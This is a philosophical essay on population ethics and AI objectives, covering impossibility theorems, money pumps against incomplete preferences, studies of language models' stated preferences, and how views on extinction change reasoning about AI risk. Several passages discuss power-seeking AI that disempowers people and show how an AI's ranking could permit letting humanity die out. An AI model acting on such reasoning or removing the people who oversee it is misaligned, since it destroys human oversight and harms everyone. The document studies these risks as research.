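### Why one unranked pair is not enough

An AI with a partial ranking cannot remove the contradiction by leaving just one comparison open. Quality is perhaps the most doubtful condition, so suppose the AI treats A and D as incomparable and keeps the other three steps. D is better than B, B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. By transitivity, D is better than A, so the AI has ranked the pair it meant to leave open, and its ranking contradicts Quality.

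The same thing happens whichever step of the cycle we give up. If the other steps all hold, they form a chain between the two outcomes that step compares, and transitivity ranks those outcomes in the opposite order. At least two steps must therefore be uncertain. Eckersley proves this for cycles of any length.

Two can be enough. The critical range from 0 to 6, used earlier to represent neutrality about adding people, gives these scores at its two ends:

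| World | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 940 |
| A+ | 11,000 | −49,000 |
| B | 20,000 | −40,000 |
| D | 30,000 | −30,000 |

For every critical level in the range, D is better than B and B is better than A+. A is incomparable with all three because it has the lowest score at one end of the range and the highest at the other. So only the steps from A+ to A and from A to D are uncertain. Eckersley mentions a related theory, Broome's vague neutral level, as a plausible example of an uncertain ranking.

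This ranking still does not satisfy Quality as Arrhenius states it. Quality requires that A, the small population of excellent lives, be at least as good as D, the huge population of barely good lives, but the ranking leaves the two incomparable. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", meaning that the ranking neither confirms the condition nor reverses it. Someone who finds Quality compelling may feel that this gives up too much.

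### The minimum amount of doubt

The second approach assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Suppose a cycle has n steps, and let vᵢ be the probability that the correct ranking violates step i. No complete, transitive ranking satisfies every step, so each ranking violates at least one. The probabilities of violation must therefore add up to at least 1:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ 1

If each of the n steps had a chance of being wrong below 1/n, those chances would sum to less than 1. So at least one step must have a chance of 1/n or more, which is 25% in the four-step cycle. Eckersley's longer derivation reaches the same bound by finding upper and lower limits on how likely the last comparison is to go either way, given the others.

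An AI can meet this bound exactly by assigning 25% probability to each of four rankings that each violate a different condition. It would then be 75% confident in each condition, but it could not be more than 75% confident in every condition. If it were certain of Egalitarian Dominance, at least one of the other three conditions would have at least a one-third chance of being wrong. The bound also allows an AI to reject Quality outright and be certain of the other three conditions, as a total utilitarian would be.

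We can use this to check a trained system. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of the four steps when asked about them separately. The chances of violation would then be 10% each and sum to only 40%, which is impossible for any probability distribution over complete, transitive rankings. Eckersley says that an agent acting on such answers would have self-contradictory preferences. Each answer could look reasonable on its own, so we would have to compare all four to find the problem.

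### Learning values from people

Many AI systems learn their objectives from human feedback instead of having them written by hand, often by asking people which of two outputs or outcomes they prefer. Eckersley thinks this is a sensible way to build a system but that it doesn't avoid the theorems. A learned objective that gives each outcome a number must still violate one of the conditions. The people giving the feedback may also accept all four conditions, in which case their answers will contain the cycle.

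Suppose equal numbers of people compare the two worlds in each step, and all of them prefer the one the condition favours. A standard method would give each world a score and use the difference between two scores to predict how often people prefer one to the other. Each world wins one comparison and loses one, so the scores that best fit this feedback are all equal. The AI would be indifferent between D and B, although everyone is better off in D and every person asked about that pair preferred it. More feedback of the same kind would not change this. If some comparisons appeared more often than others, the scores would differ, but the AI's ranking would depend partly on which questions the designers asked most.

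Some systems let people answer that they are unsure or indifferent. Eckersley objects that these systems usually treat such an answer either as uninformative or as a sign that the options are about equally good. He thinks a person may instead be torn between two aims that cannot be traded off against each other, and that a system should be able to represent this.

His argument works only if people's answers form a cycle. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion would prefer D to A, and an AI could learn her ranking without contradiction. Learning from many people is harder because they may disagree about which condition to reject. This problem comes from combining different people's values, and it would remain even if each person were consistent.

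### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley also suggests that uncertain objectives could make powerful AI safer. Many researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt some of the same subgoals. In particular, an AI with almost any specific goal may have reason to take power away from people who could interfere with it. Eckersley believes that this danger is closely connected to moral certainty, and draws a parallel with totalitarian politics. He offers two conjectures, neither of which he proves:

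- The totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

The uncertainty theorems give little support to the second conjecture. They require doubt about some comparisons in each cycle, but an AI could have that doubt and still be sure that controlling more resources would be useful. If extra resources would help it under the total view, the average view and a critical-level view, it does not need to know which view is correct before acquiring them. An AI that expects to learn more about what is right may have a reason to keep people around to correct it, but that reason depends on how it learns, not just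 on its uncertainty.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Perhaps we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves (2017) notes that every impossibility theorem then known includes a condition that rules out this conclusion or a close relative. Accepting all these conclusions would therefore avoid every one of those theorems. The total view accepts them and violates none of the other conditions.

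The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that our intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is one of the best candidates for revision. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), summarise several reasons for distrusting that intuition. We are bad at imagining very large numbers and at adding up many small amounts. We may picture ourselves as members of each population and so favour the one in which we would be better off. We may also imagine lives barely worth living as worse than they are, and react as if they were not worth living.

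Parfit (2016) was not convinced by the point about large numbers. He replied that we can understand the claim that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones, even if we cannot picture the numbers involved. His reply answers only that explanation and does not show that people have the right kind of life in mind when they call the conclusion repugnant.

Zuber and 28 co-authors, including Broome, Fleurbaey, Greaves and Tarsney, agree in a joint statement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but as a group they neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion. Some of them also argue that average utilitarianism has a similar implication when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people live at welfare level −100. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, while adding 9,000 people at 1 raises it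 to −9.1, so adding the 9,000 barely good lives is better on the average view. If the best-known alternative to the total view also has results like this, they are a weaker reason to reject the total view.

The statement weakens Eckersley's case, because an AI that accepted the Repugnant Conclusion would not obviously be making a mistake. But it is not a recommendation to build one. The 29 authors agree that a theory with this implication is still a candidate, which is very different from agreeing to act on it, and they disagree about the arguments.

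Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion may also not be enough to escape the impossibility theorems. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, point out that some later theorems rely only on avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a population of excellent lives can be worse than one that combines any number of terrible lives with enough barely good ones. On the total view, ten billion people at welfare level 100 are worse than a billion people at −100 together with 1.2 trillion people at 1. Someone who can accept a huge population of barely good lives might still object if it also included a billion terrible ones.

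### Denying that good lives offset bad ones

Knutsson objects to the conditions from the opposite direction. He holds that no amount of happiness can make up for someone else's suffering, so he rejects conditions that allow this trade. Arrhenius's third theorem uses one called Non-Extreme Priority. Under this condition, there is some number n for which a population with n very good lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as a population with n + 1 barely good lives, whoever else exists. If a million is enough, for example, then a million people at welfare level 100 and one person at −1 are at least as good as a million and one people at 1. Knutsson thinks the second population is better, because nobody in it has a bad life. The fourth, fifth and sixth theorems use a more general version of this condition, so his objection applies to them too.

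This objection does not affect the four-condition proof, where everyone has a life worth living. To avoid that proof, Knutsson relies on the stronger claim that positive welfare does not exist. On his view, as on Gloor's tranquilism, an experience can at best be free of anything bad, so there would be no lives at 1, 2, 3 or 100 to compare. He adds that when philosophers describe lives with low positive welfare, they usually include illness, boredom or other problems, which may be why these lives seem worse.

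Like other minimalists, Knutsson thinks that no populated world is better than an empty one. His view is consistent, but it avoids the impossibility theorems by taking a very controversial position on the empty world.

Knutsson is right that the theorems depend on judgements that some people reject. Calling a theory unsatisfactory because it violates Non-Extreme Priority assumes that a satisfactory theory must allow good lives to offset bad ones. But his alternative also depends on a judgement that some people reject, since many find it much harder to believe that happiness has no positive value than to reject one of Arrhenius's conditions.

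### Small steps and risky choices

Some philosophers accept that the conditions sound plausible but question their justification. In *Some possibilities in population axiology*, Thomas (2018) objects that some of the theorems rely on Inequality Aversion, a condition that is only supposedly egalitarian. It does favour equality, but it can also favour imposing large losses on some people to give others small gains. In the example, moving from A+ to B takes 99 units from each of ten people to give each of the others one. A person could care a great deal about equality and still think this is too much to take from anyone for such small gains.

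One can defend Inequality Aversion by breaking the change into small steps. It seems reasonable to make a few people slightly worse off if this helps enough others who are much worse off. If we repeat this often enough, the small losses add up to large ones. The defence assumes that a finite number of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare, an assumption philosophers call Finite Fine-Grainedness.

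Someone can deny this by holding that the best lives contain goods of a different order, so that no finite series of slight changes leads from them to a barely good life. She could then rank populations lexically, comparing these higher goods first and using lesser goods only to break ties. In the example, she could rank A+ above B because ten people in A+ have such goods and nobody in B does. This ranking violates Inequality Aversion as stated, but her view removes the main argument for applying that condition to welfare levels so far apart.

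In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021), Thornley grants that lexical views escape Arrhenius's original theorems. But every action that affects population could have more than one result, so we need to rank prospects, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. Thornley proves new theorems about ranking prospects without assuming Finite Fine-Grainedness. Risk might bring the problem back because, even if welfare cannot fall gradually from an excellent life to a barely good one, the chance of having an excellent life can fall gradually from 100% to zero.

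This extension matters for AI because an AI never knows exactly what its actions will lead to. A lexical ranking of outcomes that are known for sure might satisfy every condition the AI's designer cares about and still violate some plausible condition when the AI uses it to compare risky plans.

### Whether the theorems undermine moral judgement

Moberger argues that we need not distrust moral intuition in general, even if our most carefully considered moral beliefs contradict one another. If he is right, such contradictions alone do not rule out using moral intuition to train an AI. He agrees that we would lose confidence in arithmetic if 1 + 1 = 2 contradicted 2 + 2 = 4, because we think both are beyond doubt. But contradictions do not always have this effect. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. One of these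 beliefs must be false, yet we are still extremely reliable at picking losing tickets.

In a lottery with a trillion tickets, the doubt is spread so thinly that we can be almost certain any given ticket will lose. With only four conditions, Eckersley's bound implies that some condition has at least a 25% chance of being false. Moberger's argument is stronger when he points out that the conditions are not equally compelling. He discusses the third theorem, which includes a condition much like Quality. Many philosophers already reject that condition, and the others together form an argument against it, so we can put most of the doubt there without becoming less sure of anything else.

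He also notes that a general principle can be false but nearly true, as Newtonian mechanics is. Finding exceptions to Newton's laws gave no one reason to doubt that apples fall, and rejecting Quality would likewise give an AI no reason to doubt that D is better than B, or that a planet of good lives is better than one where the same people live in misery.

### How much depends on the dispute

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest that policy may depend less on these disputes than it seems, because different theories can support the same policy for different reasons. One of their examples, which they present as plausible but not proven, is investing in girls' education in developing countries. Women who benefit might choose to have fewer children, which the total view counts as a loss if those children would have had good lives. But average welfare would rise, and if the investment also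 reduced the threat from climate change, more people might live good lives in the long run. The total and average views would then both support it. Whether they would agree in a real case depends on the facts.

They also show that we can satisfy many of the conditions if we apply them only to populations of realistic size. The lower limit could be the number of people who have ever lived. This excludes a world in which no one ever existed, but it includes a future in which humanity dies out, since past people still count. The upper limit could be 10⁵⁸, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create with the energy available in the universe. An AI could rank populations between these limits by total welfare and let the value of extra people level off above the upper limit. This ranking satisfies bounded versions of the conditions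 in another of Arrhenius's theorems. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of barely good lives can outweigh every population of excellent ones.

The authors recognise that this may not remove what people found repugnant. Suppose an excellent life has a welfare of 100 and a barely good one has a welfare of 1. Within the limits, 10⁵⁸ barely good lives would still be better than any population of fewer than 10⁵⁶ excellent lives, which is far more than the ten billion in Parfit's original example. The authors also suspect that someone could prove new impossibility theorems for bounded populations, but they do not prove any. Whether such theorems would matter depends on whether people object to the size of the trade between quantity and quality, or only to its having no limit.

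## Whether an incomplete ranking can guide choice

An AI can use a critical range to avoid ranking populations in a circle, because the range leaves some populations incomparable, but the AI still has to choose between them. Even if its ranking is consistent, a series of permissible choices could lead it to an outcome that it ranks below the one it started with. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes incomplete rankings irrational or only shows that agents need an extra rule for using them.

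### A money pump through an empty plan

Suppose an AI is planning the population of a lifeless planet and makes all its choices before it creates anyone. It uses critical levels from 0 to 6, so one plan is better than another only if it scores at least as high at every level and higher at some level.

| Plan | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives at 5 | 5 | −1 |
| No one lives | 0 | 0 |
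| Ana lives at 4.9 | 4.9 | −1.1 |

Suppose an AI starts with a plan for Ana to live at welfare level 5. This plan is better than one for her to live at 4.9, but the empty plan is incomparable with both. If someone offers to swap the AI's plan for the empty plan, it may accept, because the empty plan is not worse. It may then swap the empty plan for Ana at 4.9 for the same reason. Its ranking permitted both swaps, but it now has a worse plan than the one it started with. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because an exploiter could keep the lost 0.1 as a fee.

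The exploiter can repeat this. After a second round trip through the empty plan, Ana would live at 4.8, and after 49 round trips she would live at 0.1. The process stops there because this ranking places a life at 0 below the empty plan.

A single critical level would prevent the loss. At a level of 4, the AI would refuse to give up Ana's life at 5. At a level of 6, it would switch to the empty plan and stay there. At a level of 5, the first two plans would be equally good, but the AI would still refuse the second swap because Ana's life at 4.9 would score −0.1.

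*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) calls incomparability in an agent's preferences a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after a small change to one of the options, as with the legal and musical careers. The pump relies on this, since a loss of 0.1 is too small to make Ana's life worse than the empty plan.

### The case for complete rankings

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain theorems rule out incomplete preferences in advanced AI. The theorems supposedly show that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number and chooses the act with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers.

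Thornley checked the theorems that these writers cite and found none that shows this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It does not cover losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes completeness. The argument for completeness therefore has to come from money pumps, which depend on debatable assumptions about rational choice.

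The pump with Ana is a weak argument for completeness, because the AI could decline either swap without acting against its ranking. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argued in 2022 that rational preferences must be complete, agrees that a cautious agent can escape this kind of pump. The first swap cannot lead to anything better than Ana at 5 and might lead to something worse, so the agent should refuse it. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that exploits the agent's caution. In a version with populations, the AI starts with a plan for ten people to live at 5, which it can keep by declining every offer.

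| Step | If the AI accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten people at 4.9 | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | Ten people at 4.8 | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | No one | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | One person at −1 | Ten people at 5 |

The AI knows all the offers in advance, so it can work backwards from the last one:

1. At step 4, the options are incomparable. The ten people score 50 if c is 0 and −10 if c is 6, while the one person scores −1 and −7. The AI might choose either.
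2. At step 3, declining might therefore lead to one person at −1, which is worse than no one, and could not lead to anything better than no one. Caution tells the AI to accept the empty plan.
3. At step 2, the AI is in effect choosing between ten people at 4.8 and no one. These are incomparable too, so it might choose either.
4. At step 1, declining might lead to ten people at 4.8, which is worse than ten at 4.9, and could not lead to anything better than ten at 4.9. Caution tells the AI to accept.

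The AI therefore settles for ten people at 4.9 when it could have kept ten at 5 by declining everything. In the simpler pump, its ranking merely allowed a loss, but here its caution requires one. (Step 4 is also an example of greedy neutrality, because the ranking does not put ten good lives above one bad life.)

The argument assumes that what an agent may choose at each step depends only on what it can still bring about. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. The main replies each reject one of these assumptions.

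### Remembering what one has turned down

One reply is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and sticking to it. The AI could decide at the start to decline all four offers. The strongest form of resolute choice requires an agent to follow its plan even when it now prefers to do something else, which seems irrational. A weaker form requires the agent to follow the plan only as long as it does not prefer to deviate. The weaker form is enough here, because at step 4 the AI does not prefer one person at −1 to ten people at 5.

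Gustafsson accepts that the weaker rule would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. By step 4, the AI can no longer choose the empty plan, and he thinks that having passed it up is a sunk cost. If the two remaining options are incomparable, he finds it hard to see why choosing either would be irrational.

Thornley proposes that an agent must not choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. The agent can follow this rule without adopting a plan at the start. In the first pump, an AI that gave up Ana at 5 for the empty plan would have to refuse Ana at 4.9. In the second, an AI that reached step 4 would have turned down the empty plan, so it could not choose one person at −1.

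Thornley argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to choose between B and C. It will go on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The rule could then force it to act against its preferences only if, say, the rule excluded B for being worse than A, and the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, so the agent would not have gone on.

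Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule and proves more about it. At each point, the agent sets aside any available plan it ranks below another, then chooses any remaining plan that it does not rank below any that was available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The result holds for agents that choose the best-looking plan at each point, as long as the probabilities of events do not depend on what they plan to do afterwards. For agents that predict their own later choices, it holds without that condition.

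A drawback of these rules is that they make what an AI may do depend on its past options. Suppose two AIs have the same ranking, and each must choose between creating Ana at 4.9 and creating no one. The first AI once turned down the option of creating Ana at 5, and the second never had that option. Only the second may create her, although her life would be the same in either case. It is strange for whether an AI may create someone to depend on an option it never took.

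To follow these rules, an AI also needs a reliable record of past options. If one AI swaps Ana at 5 for the empty plan and then hands over to a successor that doesn't know this, the successor may swap the empty plan for Ana at 4.9. Together they incur a loss that each would have avoided alone. The rules can also leave an AI with no permitted option. Suppose it swaps Ana at 5 for the empty plan, which then unexpectedly becomes impossible, leaving only Ana at 4.9 and Ana at 4.8. Thornley's rule forbids both, because both are worse than Ana at 5. Thornley points out that we can blame bad results in such cases on the AI's ignorance instead of its preferences, but the AI still needs some way to choose.

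Another worry is that an agent following such a rule will gradually come to behave as if its ranking were complete. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay all along. He also proves that when unexpected options appear, there is a limit to how much of its ranking the agent can effectively complete. A commenter on the post objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the restriction all happens at the agent's first choice.

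This matters more for an AI planning a population than for a mule. Petersen's rule keeps the AI from ending up with Ana at 4.9 when it could have had Ana at 5, but it allows either Ana at 5 or no one. If the AI arbitrarily chooses the empty plan and cannot reverse that choice, its ranking remains incomplete, but the incompleteness can no longer affect Ana.

### Whether an AI has to avoid exploitation

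Even if money pumps show that incomplete preferences are irrational, advanced AI may still have them. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that being exploitable in theory harms an agent only if someone actually exploits it. The exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the right offers. Complete preferences would also not protect an AI from more ordinary methods, such as feeding it false information.

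Bales adds that avoiding every money pump has drawbacks. Making an AI behave exactly as if it maximised expected utility may require an impractical amount of computation, and developers might do better to work on other abilities instead. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in competitive markets. He concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may make an AI's preferences more complete and consistent without making them fully so.

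In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility. They suggest that designers could build AI systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited area but do not fit any single utility function. For example, a system could give an option a range of values, similar to a critical range, instead of one number.

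Bales's argument is mainly about what AI systems will be like, and it gives less reassurance about what an AI with gaps in its ranking would do. Exploitation may be rare, but the pump with Ana does not need an exploiter. Plans often change for ordinary reasons, such as a change in costs or a new instruction, and an AI revising its plans for such reasons could switch to the empty plan and then to a plan worse than its original one.

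### Four rules for choosing across a gap

An AI that avoids inferior plans must still choose between incomparable ones. Suppose that everyone now alive will fare equally well whatever the AI does, and that it can either enable ten billion more people to live at welfare level 5 or let humanity die out. The populated future scores 50 billion if c is 0 and −10 billion if c is 6, so it is incomparable with the empty one. If the AI chooses the empty future, eventually no one will be left to consult or to correct it.

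The simplest rule is to choose any option that no other option beats. This permits both futures, so the AI could choose between them by tossing a coin. The rule also gives the AI no reason to wait. Letting one more generation live at 5 before humanity dies out is incomparable with both of the original options, so it is permitted too. The AI might wait to learn more if the gap represented ignorance about the correct critical level, but if the two futures really are incomparable, there is no fact to discover about which one is better.

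The AI could instead defer to people, which works better because they are alive when it makes the choice and can tell it what they want. However, they may disagree or find the futures incomparable themselves. An AI told to obey whatever instructions people give at any time could also let humanity die out without breaking that rule, since nobody would then be giving instructions. To prevent this, a designer would have to forbid the AI from removing the people it defers to unless they agree. That prohibition does not follow from the ranking. It could come from the kind of standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, which people negotiate for the role an AI is meant to play, since an assistant's role need not include deciding whether humanity continues.

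A third rule is to keep to the current course unless something better is available. An AI following this rule would not stop people who were going to have children, but it also would not intervene if humanity were already dying out, even if it could do so without sacrificing anything. Its choice between the same two futures would depend on which one was already under way.

Keeping to the current course can also make the AI miss improvements. Suppose it plans for Ana to live at 5 and could swap to the empty plan, then to Ana at 5.1. It refuses the first swap because the empty plan is not better, so it never reaches 5.1. The AI researcher John Wentworth once defended preferences of this kind with the example of an agent that keeps whichever of two pizzas it has. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell withdrew the defence and argued that incomplete preferences imply an inferior strategy.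 Petersen's results count against that general claim, since an AI that compared whole plans could choose the route to 5.1.

The remaining rule, which leaves no options unranked, is to assign probabilities to complete rankings and maximise the expected score. Each person contributes w − c to the score, so their expected contribution is w minus the average value of c. The AI therefore makes the same choices as a critical-level utilitarian whose level is that average. If every level from 0 to 6 is equally likely, the average is 3 and each life at 5 adds 2, so the AI chooses the populated future. It also avoids the pump with Ana, because the three plans score 2, 0 and 1.9.

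With other probabilities, the AI chooses the empty future. If it is 90% confident that c is 6 and 10% confident that c is 0, the average is 5.4, and each life at 5 subtracts 0.4. The rule can satisfy Eckersley's bounds on uncertainty and still lead the AI to end humanity because of a modest difference in the probabilities.

The choice also depends on how the AI uses the probabilities. Suppose c has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 6. A life at 2 probably improves the world, but its expected score is 2 − 2.4, or −0.4. An AI that followed the ranking most likely to be correct would create that life, but one that maximised expected score would not.

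Deferring to people suits this case best of the four rules, but only with the prohibition on removing them. Without that prohibition, all four rules can permit or even require the AI to let humanity die out. The prohibition limits the AI's authority, so people could accept it without agreeing about how good an empty world is.

### What language models' choices show

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of whether the preferences that language models state are complete and transitive. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility and some random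 variation.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, and a single set of utilities predicted models' choices better as the models got larger. This is good evidence that the models' stated preferences are mostly transitive, at least over these outcomes.

The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' average confidence as a proxy for it, reasoning that a more decisive model ranks more pairs. But if the only allowed answers are "A" and "B", a model has no way to mark two outcomes as incomparable. The fitted utilities also hide any gaps in the ranking, because they put every outcome on the same numerical scale.

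In one example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose "A" when comparing $3,000 with a car, regardless of which was option A. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as expressing indifference, and they show that treating them as a 50–50 split improves the fit of their statistical model. But a preferential gap could produce the same pattern, since a large enough change can settle a choice between incomparable things. A better test would be to raise $3,000 to $3,010. If GPT-4o were indifferent, it should now choose the money, but if it had a preferential gap, it might still choose "A".

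Other work supports the worry about forced choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI usually makes people state a preference between any two options, even when they would rather answer that the options are incomparable. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models reason about preferences that leave some questions unsettled. When the researchers removed "uncertain" as an option from one task, almost all of the "uncertain" answers became "yes" rather than splitting evenly between "yes" and "no". The models were reasoning about preferences described to them, not their own, but the result shows that a forced choice can make uncertainty look like a definite view.

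*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" when they face a moral dilemma. This comes closer to testing completeness, though "Depends" could mean that the model needs more information. The paper reports how often models give these answers but excludes them from its rankings, which therefore cover only decisive choices. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how likely a model is to pick any option from a menu, but a model could pick one every time and still have gaps in its ranking.

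*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. The models also passed checks for transitivity.

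Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for outcomes that a model ranked high beat work for outcomes it ranked low in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate test, the researchers used the same outcome in both prompts and in only one of them urged the models to do well. Work from that prompt won 76.8% of decided comparisons, so the models were able to improve.

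A model's stated ranking may therefore reveal little about what it would do in other settings. The evidence is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But those questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, were still about preferences, so the finding may not extend to tasks such as writing a better essay.

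None of these studies reports a comparison between an empty world and a populated one. Mazeika and colleagues' examples include an asteroid causing "global devastation", but not a world with no one in it, and all of Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes concern lives saved or policies. We cannot infer from their results whether a model would rank a lifeless planet consistently or whether its ranking would have a gap there.

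The pump with Ana suggests a test. Researchers could describe a modestly good life and ask a model whether creating someone to live it would be better than creating no one, with "neither" and "equally good" as separate answers. They could then make the life slightly better or worse and ask again. If the model were indifferent, its answer should change, but if its ranking had a gap, the answer might stay the same. Offering the same plans one at a time, as swaps, would show whether the model takes into account what it has already given up.

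## How the choice of view changes reasoning about extinction risk from AI

People who decide how fast to build advanced AI are already affecting the chance that anyone survives. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of a chance of annihilation above 95%. How much we should give up to lower these chances depends on how bad extinction would be. Theories of population ethics disagree about that by large factors, and some imply that extinction would be an improvement.

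### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a larger gap between the first two outcomes. He thought the gap between the last two was very much larger, because survivors could rebuild after the first war, while the second would end human history.

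Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and each has 5 units of welfare still ahead. Suppose also that if anyone survives, a trillion more people will eventually live, each with a lifetime welfare of 5. Killing 99% of people removes 39.6 billion units of welfare. Killing the remaining 80 million removes another 0.4 billion and prevents the trillion later lives. The table shows how much worse or better each step makes the outcome, in billions of units.

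| View | From peace to 99% killed | From 99% killed to everyone killed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 39.6 worse | 5,000.4 worse |
| Critical level of 4 | 39.6 worse | 1,000.4 worse |
| Critical level of 6 | 39.6 worse | 999.6 better |
| Only existing people count | 39.6 worse | 0.4 worse |
| Critical range from 0 to 6 | 39.6 worse | Incomparable |

On the total view, the second gap is larger than the first, as Parfit thought, by a factor of about 126. If only existing people count, the first gap is 99 times the second. With a critical level of 6, extinction is better than even peace, because each of the trillion later lives would count as a loss.

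The last row represents neutrality about adding people, understood as incomparability. This view has the strange implication that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, but a war that kills everyone is not. Compared directly with peace, extinction is 5,040 billion worse if the critical level is 0 and 960 billion better if it is 6, so the two are incomparable.

This is another case of greedy neutrality, which Mogensen points out can also cancel other reasons against extinction. Suppose human survival has some further value, H. In the example, peace is better than extinction only if H is at least 960 billion units, which is 24 times the welfare that everyone now alive has ahead of them. If ten trillion people would follow instead of one trillion, H would have to be at least 9,960 billion, so adding more good lives to the future makes it harder to show that survival is better. If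 the range has no upper limit, no finite value of H would make peace better than extinction.

### The value of humanity itself

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, apart from any value in adding happy lives. On Mogensen's account of the argument, humanity has this value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and the right response to something so valuable includes caring whether it continues to exist. People who love Fra Angelico's paintings want them to last, but need not want there to be as many paintings as possible. Similarly, we can want humanity to continue for a long time without wanting the largest possible population.

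If Frick is right, a person who is neutral about creating happy people still has a reason to prevent AI from killing everyone. But when that person ranks outcomes, the value of humanity takes the place of H, so the neutrality of the later lives can cancel that value. To avoid this, Frick would have to show that humanity's value is extremely large, or reject one of the principles that make neutrality greedy.

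Mogensen also doubts that humanity is the right kind of thing to value in this way. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general bias towards keeping existing things of value, but applied it only to things that are good on the whole. Humanity is capable of great evil, and Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. Someone with Cohen's bias would also want to protect other species, many of which humans are destroying, and might therefore have mixed feelings about humanity's survival.

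It is also unclear what has to survive. *‘Humanity’* discusses a case from the end of Frick's paper, in which people continue to exist but each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of earlier generations. Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost, so he cannot mean only the biological species. This matters for AI because machines might preserve our knowledge and culture after the last human died. Mogensen suggests people who want to conserve humanity as it is will probably require its descendants to resemble us in mind and body, which would exclude very alien successors.

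Frick's approach assumes that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Comparativists, who think that never existing can be worse for a person than existing, may not need a separate value for humanity to explain why extinction would be bad.

Handfield's *A good exit* instead traces the strongest reasons to prolong the species to the projects and attachments of the last few generations. Many projects matter to the people working on them partly because others will carry them on. If humanity is about to die out, those people lose something important even if no one kills them.

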